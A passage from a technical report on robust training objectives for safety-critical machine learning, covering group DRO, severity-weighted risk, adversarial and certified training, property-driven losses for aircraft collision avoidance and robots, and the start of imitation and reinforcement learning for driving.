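4. Update the model by gradient descent, with this group's loss multiplied by $q_g$.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After one visit to each, the weights are about 0.46 and 0.54. After ten visits to each with unchanged losses, they are about 0.14 and 0.86. If the second group's loss then drops below the first's, the weights start to shift back toward the first group. Tracking the weights changes the running time by less than 5%.

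### Sagawa and colleagues' experiments

Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets in which a shortcut works for most training examples but fails for a small group. They made Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Water birds usually appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" in the second sentence usually signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 of the 206,175 examples the second sentence contains such a word and follows from the first.

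With ordinary settings, group DRO substantially improved accuracy on the worst group in only one of the three datasets, Waterbirds, where it rose from 60.0% with ERM to 76.9%. Accuracy was 41.1% with both methods on CelebA, and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. The networks had fitted nearly all their training examples, so every group's training loss was close to zero and no group had a much higher loss for group DRO to prioritise. Example weights lose their effect in large networks for the same reason.

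Sagawa and colleagues therefore used two of the remedies that also help example weighting work. They either raised the penalty on large parameters, to 1,000 times its usual strength for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds, or stopped training early. With the stronger penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ERM. Regularisation alone was harmful on Waterbirds, where the stronger penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

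They then tuned each method separately and compared group DRO with both ERM and fixed weights, which made every group count equally:

| | ERM | Fixed group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
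| MultiNLI, average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fixed weights achieved most of that improvement on the two image datasets, so much of the benefit there came from giving small groups more weight. On MultiNLI, fixed weights seem to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct for that during training because it sets each group's weight by its loss rather than its size.

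Models also tend to do worse on new data from small groups than their training loss on those groups suggests. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.03 to that of a group of 5,600. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

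### Adding severity and a tolerance

Group DRO as described ignores how much harm an error does. If a car often misreads snow-covered parking signs, that group may have the highest loss although very little depends on it. The National Academies propose a learning task that includes harm. Engineers would divide the task into scenarios, attach a severity to each and specify a range of plausible mixes of scenarios. Training would have to bring safety risk below a chosen tolerance for every mix in that range. In symbols, with $\pi_s$ for the share of scenario $s$, $\Pi$ for the set of plausible mixes and $\tau$ for the tolerance:

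$$\sum_s \pi_s \times \text{severity}_s \times P(\text{failure in } s) \;\le\; \tau \qquad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

In an invented example with two scenarios, a model misreads 5% of parking signs, with a severity of 1, and misses 1% of pedestrians at night, with a severity of 1,000. Group DRO applied to error rates would concentrate on the signs. If the night scenario makes up 0.5% of cases in the training data but could reach 5% in winter, the safety risk is about 0.10 with the training mix and 0.55 with the winter mix. With a tolerance of 0.2, only the first is acceptable. Even if the model read every sign correctly, the winter risk would still be 0.50. To meet the tolerance in winter with the same error rate on signs, the model would have to miss no more than about 0.3% of the pedestrians.

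Group DRO trains for every mixture of groups, even one of only pedestrians at night, while the committee's version covers only plausible mixtures. Engineers can stop once they meet the tolerance, much as they can with aviation's maximum failure rates. A developer could approximate the scheme by multiplying each group's loss by its severity and running group DRO with limits on the mixture.

So far this is a proposal for research. The committee wants benchmark datasets built in this form and says that few public datasets of any kind exist for safety-critical applications. It warns that one model prepared for every mix may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. It expects better results from systems that adapt to the current mix, for instance by switching between models.

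### When DRO gives the same classifier as ERM

Without groups, DRO can fail in a surprising way. For a classifier that is simply right or wrong, each error has a loss of 1 and each correct answer a loss of 0. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that in this case

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{error rate}}{\alpha}\right)$$

When every error has the same loss, the worst fraction of cases includes as many errors as fit, so a classifier with fewer errors never has a higher CVaR. The two pedestrian detectors from the start of the report had error rates of 1.0% (A) and 0.8% (B), so their CVaRs over the worst 5% of frames are 20% and 16%. B has the lower CVaR even though it misses four times as many pedestrians. A has the lower CVaR only if the loss on each frame reflects harm, in which case the figures are about 20 for A and 80 for B.

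Hu and colleagues proved a similar result for a wide class of DRO objectives, in which $\mathcal{Q}$ contains all distributions within some distance of the training data. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%, ranking classifiers by that rate gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate. Training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, so DRO and ERM may produce different models in practice. But they showed that DRO then amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which gives no general protection against distribution shift.

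Zhai and colleagues' solution is to use several models and pick one at random for each case. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every example. The worst tenth of cases then has an expected error rate of 20%, compared with 100% for a single model. Average accuracy is still 90%, so the method spreads the errors out without reducing their expected number. This could help a self-driving car, whose cameras record the same pedestrian in many frames.

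The results above depend on DRO being free to reweight each example separately. Hu and colleagues therefore ask the user to supply groups, such as types of object or the times and places of data collection, so that the weights of all examples in a group rise or fall together. They tested this with simple linear models in twelve experiments. Grouped DRO had a lower error rate than ERM on the worst permitted mixture in eleven of them, but also a higher average error rate in eleven. The increase in average error was sometimes large, as on one version of a letter-recognition task, where it rose from 17.5% to 34.2% while the worst-mixture error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%.

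### Wrong labels that look like hard cases

An example can have a high loss because it is difficult or because it is mislabelled, and the two cannot be distinguished by loss alone. Suppose 1% of training frames have wrong labels. A detector that recognised every pedestrian correctly would have its highest losses on those frames, so minimising CVaR over the worst 1% would push it to reproduce the wrong labels. Hu and colleagues found in their experiments that DRO without groups had a higher average error rate than ERM in all twelve cases, and they suspect that its sensitivity to outliers was the reason.

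Group DRO is less sensitive to a few wrong labels because it averages the loss over a whole group. It is still vulnerable when wrong labels are concentrated in one group, such as dark, rainy images, where annotators probably make more mistakes. That group's loss would stay high however well the model did, and its weight would keep growing. The same would happen to a group that is inherently unpredictable, such as patients with very few test results. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which fine-tuned large language models, tries to limit this by capping the weights and raising them only for groups with excess loss. With a 70-billion-parameter model, standard group DRO had a lower loss than ordinary fine-tuning, and the new variant lowered the loss per group by a further 34% on average.

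### Groups missing from the list

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it protects only the listed groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives conditions under which an unlisted group ends up with a higher loss than under ERM. This can happen because the model improves on the listed groups partly at the expense of performance elsewhere, and nothing in the objective limits the loss on an unlisted group.

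Some methods try to discover the groups automatically, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares several. GEORGE clusters the internal features of an ERM model and runs group DRO on the clusters. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong and trains a second model with extra weight on them. In one test on skin images, those examples got 50 times the normal weight. JTT presumably collects mislabelled examples too.

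Many of these methods train without group labels but then use them to choose settings, as JTT did in that comparison. *ProME* (2026) also infers groups for training and then selects its model with labelled validation groups. A developer who doesn't know which groups matter can't do this. GEORGE avoids the problem by selecting on its own clusters, but its success depends on whether those clusters match the dangerous cases.

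### Comparisons with ERM

The best-known negative result comes from the comparison described earlier, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks. Group DRO was one of the eight specialised methods, and with settings chosen in the usual way, it averaged 1.5 points below ERM on unfamiliar domains. Most of this gap came from one of the seven datasets, DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. On the other six, group DRO averaged 70.9% and ERM 71.3%.

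This result is compatible with Sagawa and colleagues' findings. Group DRO prepares a model for new mixtures of known groups, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested it on domains missing from the training data, where its guarantee does not apply. Their result is a good reason not to expect group DRO to protect against unforeseen conditions. They also caution that other methods might still outperform ERM if tuned as carefully.

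Better ordinary training can also help the worst group. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), a stronger ERM baseline had higher worst-group accuracy than the standard one on seven of nine datasets. The largest increase, from 41.7% to 75.6%, was as big as many gains attributed to new objectives. Another option is to change the proportions of the groups in the training set, as *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) does. It cites earlier evidence that exactly equal proportions are not always best.

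Whether DRO is worth using depends on how much the mix will change. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) measured this for combining several finished models, not for training one network. ERM scored higher with no shift (78.5%, against 77.5% for DRO), but DRO scored higher with the largest shift (69.9%, against 67.1% for ERM). On income data, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) found that DRO without groups sometimes did worse than ERM on the smallest groups, and that group DRO partly solved this problem. This fits the theory of Hu and colleagues.

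Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately made the conditions harder by limiting eight of their nine image datasets to 800 training images, with only eight from each minority group. They applied group DRO to networks already trained with ERM, which may understate how well it works when used from the start of training. Worst-group accuracy rose in eight of the nine cases, but the gains varied widely. It rose from 42.1% to 75.6% on one version of a breast-cancer dataset, but only from 38.2% to 39.4% on one version of the hair-colour task. On a smile-recognition task, it fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

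Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which generates altered images to fill in the missing groups, had the highest accuracy averaged over groups in six cases. Bender helped develop the method, and in the experiment it used a classifier trained on balanced data in place of a human expert.

The validation sets in those eight datasets had two images from each minority group, so measured accuracy on each group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender concluded that choosing settings based on these accuracies was unreliable. Automatic group labelling did not help much either, because it failed to produce usable labels for four of the nine datasets.

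The evidence supports group DRO in fairly specific situations, where engineers can name the dangerous groups, expect their proportions to change, and have enough correctly labelled examples for both training and testing. If developers have only eight examples of a dangerous scenario, collecting more would probably help more than changing the objective. Researchers also usually measure success in these comparisons by accuracy on the worst group, which counts a missed pedestrian and a false alarm as equal errors unless the developer puts them in separate groups.

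## Training against worst-case inputs and towards stated properties

Adversarial training changes the training examples instead of reweighting them. At each step, an algorithm searches for a small change to the input that makes the model perform worse, and the model then learns from the changed input. The same idea extends to any region of inputs that an engineer can describe, such as all sensor readings with an obstacle less than 20 cm ahead.

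Small changes to an input can make an ordinary network fail, and its average loss does not show this weakness. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes a mobile robot that people start and stop with hand gestures. Changing each pixel by 2 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, too little for a person to see, was enough to turn a stop command into a start command. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

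### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest losses that small alterations to the inputs can produce:

$$\min_h\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(h(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the alteration, and the radius $\varepsilon$ usually limits how far any single pixel can move.

A toy pedestrian detector that takes two pixels as input shows how a step works. It computes a score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and gives "pedestrian" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A training image with a pedestrian has pixel values of 0.5 and 0.4, so the score is 0.7 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.40. Darkening the first pixel or brightening the second lowers the score. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst alteration changes the pixels to 0.4 and 0.5, which lowers the score to 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.60.

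The algorithm now takes an ordinary gradient-descent step on the altered image. With a step size of 1, the detector's weights change from 3 and −2 to about 3.18 and −1.77. The loss falls to 0.52 on the altered image and to 0.35 on the original. The next step starts with a new search, because the worst alteration depends on the current weights.

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. It finds the exact worst case for this toy detector, but in a deep network the slope changes as the input moves. Stronger attacks therefore take several smaller steps and recompute the slope after each one. The usual version, projected gradient descent (PGD), also pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted range.

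Invisible changes to an image can have large effects because images have so many pixels. Suppose a detector has 10,000 pixels as input, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in the worst direction shifts the score by 3, enough to lower the predicted probability of a pedestrian from 73% to 12%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03.

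Tests with random noise can therefore be very misleading. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They wanted each output to move by at most 0.05 when pixels changed by up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Requirement met, random changes | Requirement met, attacks |
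|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.3% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| Training against attacks | 97.0% | 98.1% | 92.4% |

Training against attacks takes more computing time because every attack step needs its own gradient. A ten-step attack makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation. This training also doesn't guarantee worst-case performance, because the attack finds an input with a high loss but not necessarily the highest.

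### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A network that has to withstand altered inputs must ignore evidence that an alteration could reverse, even if that evidence is usually right. Suppose a faint surface texture gives the correct label for 99% of images, but a change of size $\varepsilon$ can reverse it. The object's outline gives the correct label for only 90% of images but survives any such change. A classifier that uses the texture gets 99% of ordinary images right and none of the attacked ones, while one that uses the outline gets 90% of both right.

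Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) would produce a model that relies on the texture, whereas adversarial training would produce one that relies on the outline. The second model's nine-point loss of accuracy brings no benefit unless someone attacks the system or ordinary operation disturbs the texture.

TRADES, an algorithm from 2019, lets the developer set a price on robustness:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[L\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(h(x_i+\delta),\,h(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

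The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the model's output on the altered input with its output on the original, not with the label, so it measures only consistency. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. At $\beta = 0$, TRADES is ERM. At a very high $\beta$, the model minimizes the total loss by giving the same answer to every input, which makes it perfectly consistent but useless.

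On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, standard training reached 96% accuracy, while the best TRADES network reached 89% and so made nearly three times as many errors on unaltered images (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*). A developer has to choose $\beta$, as with the weights for missed pedestrians and false alarms, and the formula does not relate its value to injuries.

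### Robust overfitting, data and size

In adversarial training, a network's accuracy on attacked new images tends to peak partway through and then decline, even as its loss on attacked training images keeps falling. This pattern is called robust overfitting. Long ordinary training, by comparison, often does little harm to accuracy on new images.

The simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak, which has to be found by attacking a separate set of images. More varied training images, including artificially modified ones, also help. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) applies worst-case changes to the network's weights as well as its inputs, so that training favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly.

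Network size matters too. Lechner and colleagues cite a theorem that a model needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ examples, but about $n \times d$ to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. Their gesture-recognition task has about 1,800 training images with 196,608 values each, so by this estimate a smooth fit would need roughly 360 million parameters. The largest network they tried had 304 million.

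Their results on this task support the idea that larger networks suffer less. They fine-tuned three sizes of vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, using AWP and a radius of 8 brightness steps:

| | Parameters | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 million | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| Base | 86 million | 80.0% | 76.0% |
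| Large | 304 million | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The best network with standard training had 94.1% accuracy on new images and 0.8% under attack. Training against attacks lowered the first figure by five points and raised the second to 89.7%, which looks like a good trade if attacks are a real danger. Accuracy under attack can be the higher of the two because it was measured on a different set of images. The 89.7% is for one fairly fast attack, and a stronger one might lower it.

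Some of the other networks failed. ResNet101, a mid-sized conventional network, scored between 41% and 42% on new images after training with a radius of 4 or 8. The "idle" gesture appeared in 190 of the 459 new images (41.4%), so the network had probably learned to answer "idle" to everything. It still scored about 44% under attack, because altering an image can't change a constant answer. A robustness score therefore means little without the accuracy on unaltered images.

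### Certified training

An attack can prove that a network is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. Certified training calculates an upper bound on the worst loss over all permitted inputs, rather than searching for a bad input. Training then lowers that bound.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take the image from before, with pixels at 0.5 and 0.4 and a radius of 0.1. The first pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the second anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. A small layer computes their sum and their difference, replaces negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU), and subtracts one result from the other:

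| | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Difference | $x_1 - x_2$ | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Difference after ReLU | $\max(x_1 - x_2,\,0)$ | 0 to 0.3 |
| Score | sum minus the line above | 0.4 to 1.1 |

If the detector reports a pedestrian whenever the score exceeds 0.45, this calculation can't rule out a miss, even though no permitted image scores below 0.6. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum and the difference separately, although both depend on the same pixels. Its bound of 0.4 combines the lowest sum, which needs $x_1 = 0.4$, with the highest difference, which needs $x_1 = 0.6$, and one pixel can't have both values.

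This slack builds up from layer to layer. If a neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, its range is ten times as wide as theirs. After five such layers, the range is 100,000 times as wide as at the start, although real inputs would rarely push every neuron to its extreme at once. Certified training has to keep the ranges narrow, which it can do by shrinking the weights or making the network respond less to its inputs. Loose bounds therefore reduce accuracy, because training removes useful distinctions to satisfy a pessimistic calculation, even where the network's real worst case was already harmless.

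Splitting the range gives tighter bounds. If the calculation treats $x_1$ from 0.4 to 0.5 and $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.6 separately, the lowest possible score is 0.5 in both halves, which proves that the detector never misses this pedestrian. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, combines repeated splitting with bounds that track how neurons depend on each other (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Splitting works best on small networks because the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

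The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and the networks in the competition illustrate the gap. Two of them are vision transformers for CIFAR-10 with only two or three layers. Their designers trained them mainly on PGD attacks, adding a small interval-bound term for one. They classify 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered images correctly, and the tools try to prove that they withstand changes of one brightness step out of 255. Much of the shortfall from 96% must come from their small size, which also helps make proofs feasible. The competition also includes an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of the tasks for that network alter only one pixel.

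### From small changes to stated regions

A small radius around each training image is only one possible region. Lechner and colleagues proposed safety-domain training, in which engineers list regions $D_1, \dots, D_k$ of the input space and the correct response $z_j$ in each. The objective is

$$\min_h\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j}L\big(h(x),\,z_j\big)\right]$$

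The first term is the ordinary average loss, and the second is the average of the worst loss in each region. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.2 and a worst-case loss of 3, while a second model has 0.4 and 0.5. The second model has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.08. Adversarial training is the special case in which every region is a small neighbourhood of a training example and the first term is absent.

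A developer can use an attack to estimate the worst loss in a region, or use intervals to bound it. In the version with guarantees, training continues until the bound for every region is below a chosen threshold. This objective is closer to safety engineering than a radius around each image, because a region can describe a hazard. But the formula weights all regions equally, regardless of how often they occur or how much harm an error there would do.

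Some requirements only forbid certain outputs or combinations of outputs, without specifying a single correct one. *Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, describes six video models that label what road users and traffic lights are doing. The researchers who tested them wrote 243 logical rules, such as that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. At least 89% of the models' predictions broke one or more rules, whatever confidence threshold the researchers used. Some of the training labels also broke rules, so a model that fit the data perfectly would have reproduced those violations.

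Logic-based losses turn such rules into penalties. In DL2, one of the best-known systems, a penalty of zero means that the rule holds, and larger values mean larger violations. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives its translation:

- "$a \le b$" becomes $\max(a-b,\,0)$.
- "A and B" becomes the sum of their penalties, which is zero only if both hold.
- "A or B" becomes the product, which is zero if either holds.

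### A rule for avoiding aircraft collisions

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the oldest test case for this kind of work. An experimental version uses 45 small neural networks, each for a different class of encounter. Each network takes five measurements, including both aircraft's speeds and the distance between them, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verification tool, used these networks as its main case study.

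One of the ten standard properties says that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-rated advisory. Flinkow and colleagues show how to turn it into a loss. The region is a box in which the distance is at least 55,948 feet (17 km), the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the other's is at most 60. The angles can take any value. Inside the box, at least one other advisory must have a higher score than "clear of conflict", which is an "or" over four comparisons. Ignoring ties, DL2 gives

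$$\text{penalty} = \prod_{a}\max\big(s_{\text{clear}} - s_a,\; 0\big)$$

where $a$ runs over the four turning advisories. If "clear of conflict" scores 0.9 and the others 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the penalty is $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.0024$. It drops to zero as soon as any turn scores 0.9 or more.

The penalty in this example is tiny even though the rule is plainly broken, because a product of four small numbers is much smaller than any of them. The ordinary loss could easily outweigh it. Flinkow and colleagues use an algorithm that rebalances the two losses during training, so the developer does not have to find the right weight by hand.

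During training, an attack searches the box for the input with the highest penalty, and gradient descent then adjusts the network to lower that penalty. Even when the search stops finding violations, the network may still break the rule on inputs it didn't try, because the box contains far more inputs than any search can cover. Verifying a property means proving that it holds for the whole box. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* notes that loss-based methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees".

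After standard training, 36 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violated at least one property that applied to them, according to *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021). Thirty-four broke the rule about slow, distant aircraft, more than broke any other. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) used those 34 networks to study a method in which a verifier looks for an input that breaks the rule, training removes the violation, and the verifier checks again. The loop ends in a proof if the verifier shows that no violations remain.

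A different method, ART, made all 45 networks satisfy their properties. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks*, which proposes a competing method, reports that ART lowered accuracy by nearly 6 percentage points, even on networks that were already safe. Making a network provably safe can therefore still reduce its accuracy, even when it has only five inputs. Checking has become much faster, though. Some of the original proofs took days and some never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu tasks.

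Even a proof about the network covers only one decision at a time. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input, so a series of individually permitted advisories might still lead to a collision. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion and obtained the first sound guarantees for the whole system, but not a complete proof of safety. Another approach is to train with objectives that limit the expected cost over a whole sequence of actions.

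### Rules for a gliding drone

The training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so Flinkow and colleagues tested their method on a simulated gliding drone. Its controller takes six inputs, such as speed and pitch angle, and shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a sloping path. One rule requires the controller to pitch the drone up when it is just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. The standard network violated this rule on every input tested, whether random or chosen by an attack. After training with DL2, the network satisfied it on all random inputs and 95% of those chosen by an attack.

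The trade-off was that the controller followed its training data less closely, and its typical error rose from about 3% of the output range to about 10%. It is unclear whether this makes the drone fly worse, because the comparison scored the controller's outputs and did not report flights.

About 5% of the attacks still succeeded, so a verifier could not have proved the rule for this network. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) presents this kind of training as a way to make a later proof more likely, which seems right. The regions also have to be boxes with fixed limits. Some of the drone's original rules had limits on its height that depended on its horizontal position, and a box can't represent them exactly.

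### Lechner and colleagues' robot

Few studies have tried these objectives on a physical machine. Lechner and colleagues built a robot that follows its operator at a distance of about a metre. A laser scanner measures 541 distances around the robot, and a network turns each scan into one of seven commands: stay still, or drive forward or backward while heading straight, left or right.

They wanted a guarantee that the robot would never drive forward into something right in front of it. At safety level 1, the guarantee covered scans in which three neighbouring rays in the forward part of the scan measured less than 20 cm. At level 2, one such ray was enough. Level 3 covered still more scans by allowing longer distances on the other rays. The team enforced each level with interval bounds and then drove the robot through seven scenarios, such as a narrow hallway and a route around boxes:

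| | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network with standard training completed every task, but an attack could make it drive forward when a large object was 10 cm ahead. The other networks were provably immune to this attack but performed worse on the tasks.

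At level 3, accuracy on the training data was 57.3%. The examples are spread evenly over seven commands, four of which don't involve driving forward, so a network that never drove forward could be right at most 4/7 of the time, or 57.1%. The level 3 network had probably learned never to drive forward, which satisfies the safety requirement perfectly but fails the other three commands.

The paper also includes a theorem that if a network can't fit the ordinary data as closely as the safety threshold requires, its average loss will be higher outside the protected regions than inside them. Under some further assumptions, the extra errors should lie close to the edges of those regions. The robot's behaviour was consistent with this at levels 1 and 2, where it failed only while driving forward. A scan with the operator slightly beyond 20 cm looks much like a scan with an obstacle just within that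 distance, but the two may require opposite commands.

The gesture network, which the team trained on attacked images, had errors spread across all scenarios instead. It misread two gestures in seven scenarios both with standard training and with an attack radius of 1 brightness step, but 18 with a radius of 2. At that radius it classified only 32.5% of attacked training images correctly, so it had failed to learn the task rather than overfitted, perhaps because the team retrained only its last few layers.

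Lechner and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was not ready for robots, because the networks with standard training performed best in realistic use. This conclusion is hard to dispute for the gesture network and safety level 3, but it is less clear for levels 1 and 2, because the scenarios tested ordinary driving, not the attacks that the guarantee prevents. The results also count every failed scenario equally. A few failures might be acceptable in exchange for never driving into a person if the robot only stopped in a hallway, but not if it hit a wall. The level 2 requirement may also have been too strict, because one faulty or dusty ray out of 541 would be enough to forbid forward motion.

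### Newer methods, and driving in autumn

Part of the same group returned to the question a year later with larger networks, vision transformers, AWP and other improvements, and tested 456 models. On the laser-scanner task, the best network with a safety guarantee reached 78.7% accuracy, below the 80% that the team considered necessary for the robot. Making the networks up to 16 times as large added only a few points. Training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 20 for standard training.

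In the most informative test, a closed-loop driving simulation, each network steered a car from camera images, and Lechner and colleagues counted how often the car left the road. They trained the networks on recordings from summer and winter, then tested each one on 200 new runs in those seasons and 200 in autumn or at night, conditions absent from the training data. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. Larger networks and vision transformers tolerated adversarial training better than the original network, but none drove safely after training with a large perturbation radius.

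Adversarial training made driving in unfamiliar conditions worse, especially in autumn, even though it is meant to help networks withstand worst-case changes to their inputs. This may be partly because it lowered ordinary performance, which often falls together with performance under distribution shift. Standard training gave the best results across all four conditions, and the paper concludes that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness. The paper describes combining several improvements as more promising, and the large gesture network is the best evidence for that.

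### Why resisting tiny changes does not help in fog

A radius limits how much each pixel's brightness can change, and real changes in a scene are rarely small by this measure. A proof for changes of up to 8 steps, a common limit, does not cover fog that lifts a dark coat from a brightness of 30 to 110, a change of 80 steps. It also does not cover a white sticker on a black part of a sign, which can change a few pixels by more than 200 steps while leaving the others alone. A scratch on the lens may have the same effect.

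Increasing the radius doesn't solve the problem. With a radius of 128 steps, an attack could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could label them all correctly. Even at much smaller radii, the region consists mostly of noise patterns that no camera would record, and training on them makes the network less accurate. New objects, such as an unfamiliar type of vehicle, are harder still. The guarantee doesn't cover them because they aren't slightly altered versions of any training image.

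The National Academies make a similar point about verification, noting that simple image perturbations often can't describe changes such as weather, which matter more than attacks in most applications. They suggest representing such changes with a generative model, a network that produces images. A developer would train it to turn a few numbers into realistic variations of a scene, then verify the perception network over a range of those numbers.

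The 2026 competition includes simple versions of this idea. In one, a generator draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verification tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every combination of the five numbers within a small range. Five numbers that describe the scene are far more manageable than thousands of individual pixels. But the pictures are at most 64 pixels wide, and a proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw. If the generator draws fog badly, the guarantee may not hold for real fog, and only comparison with real camera images could reveal that.

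## Penalties and constraints for systems that act

Weighted losses, group DRO and adversarial training all score one output at a time, but each action a car or robot takes affects the situation it faces next. Developers train such systems in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record a skilled driver and train the model to choose the driver's action in each recorded situation, usually by minimising an ordinary average loss. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts by trial and error, normally in a simulator. A program gives the results a numerical score called the reward, and training makes actions that led to a high total reward more likely. Researchers call the trained model a policy in both cases.

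### Why copying good drivers is not enough

Good drivers rarely get into danger, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover. Suppose a policy makes 15 decisions per second and copies the driver correctly 99.9% of the time. Over ten seconds, the chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.999^{150}$, about 14%. The mistake might leave the car half a metre further left than any human drove. The policy has then caused its own distribution shift. It has no examples to copy from that position, so its next action is less reliable and the error can grow.

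Closed-loop imitation reduces the problem by letting the policy drive in a simulator during training, so training includes the results of its own errors. But imitation still has no separate penalty for a crash. A path that scrapes a parked car by 5 cm is almost the same as a human path that clears it by 5 cm, so the imitation loss hardly differs between them.

### Waymo's safety reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added a simple safety reward to imitation. The team, mostly from the robotaxi company Waymo, called its method BC-SAC and maximised

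$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + w\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the expected total reward, where $R_t$ is the reward at time step $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the second term, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the human's action $a$ in situation $s$, so this term is ordinary imitation. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. In situations far from any recorded one, the policy learns only from the reward.

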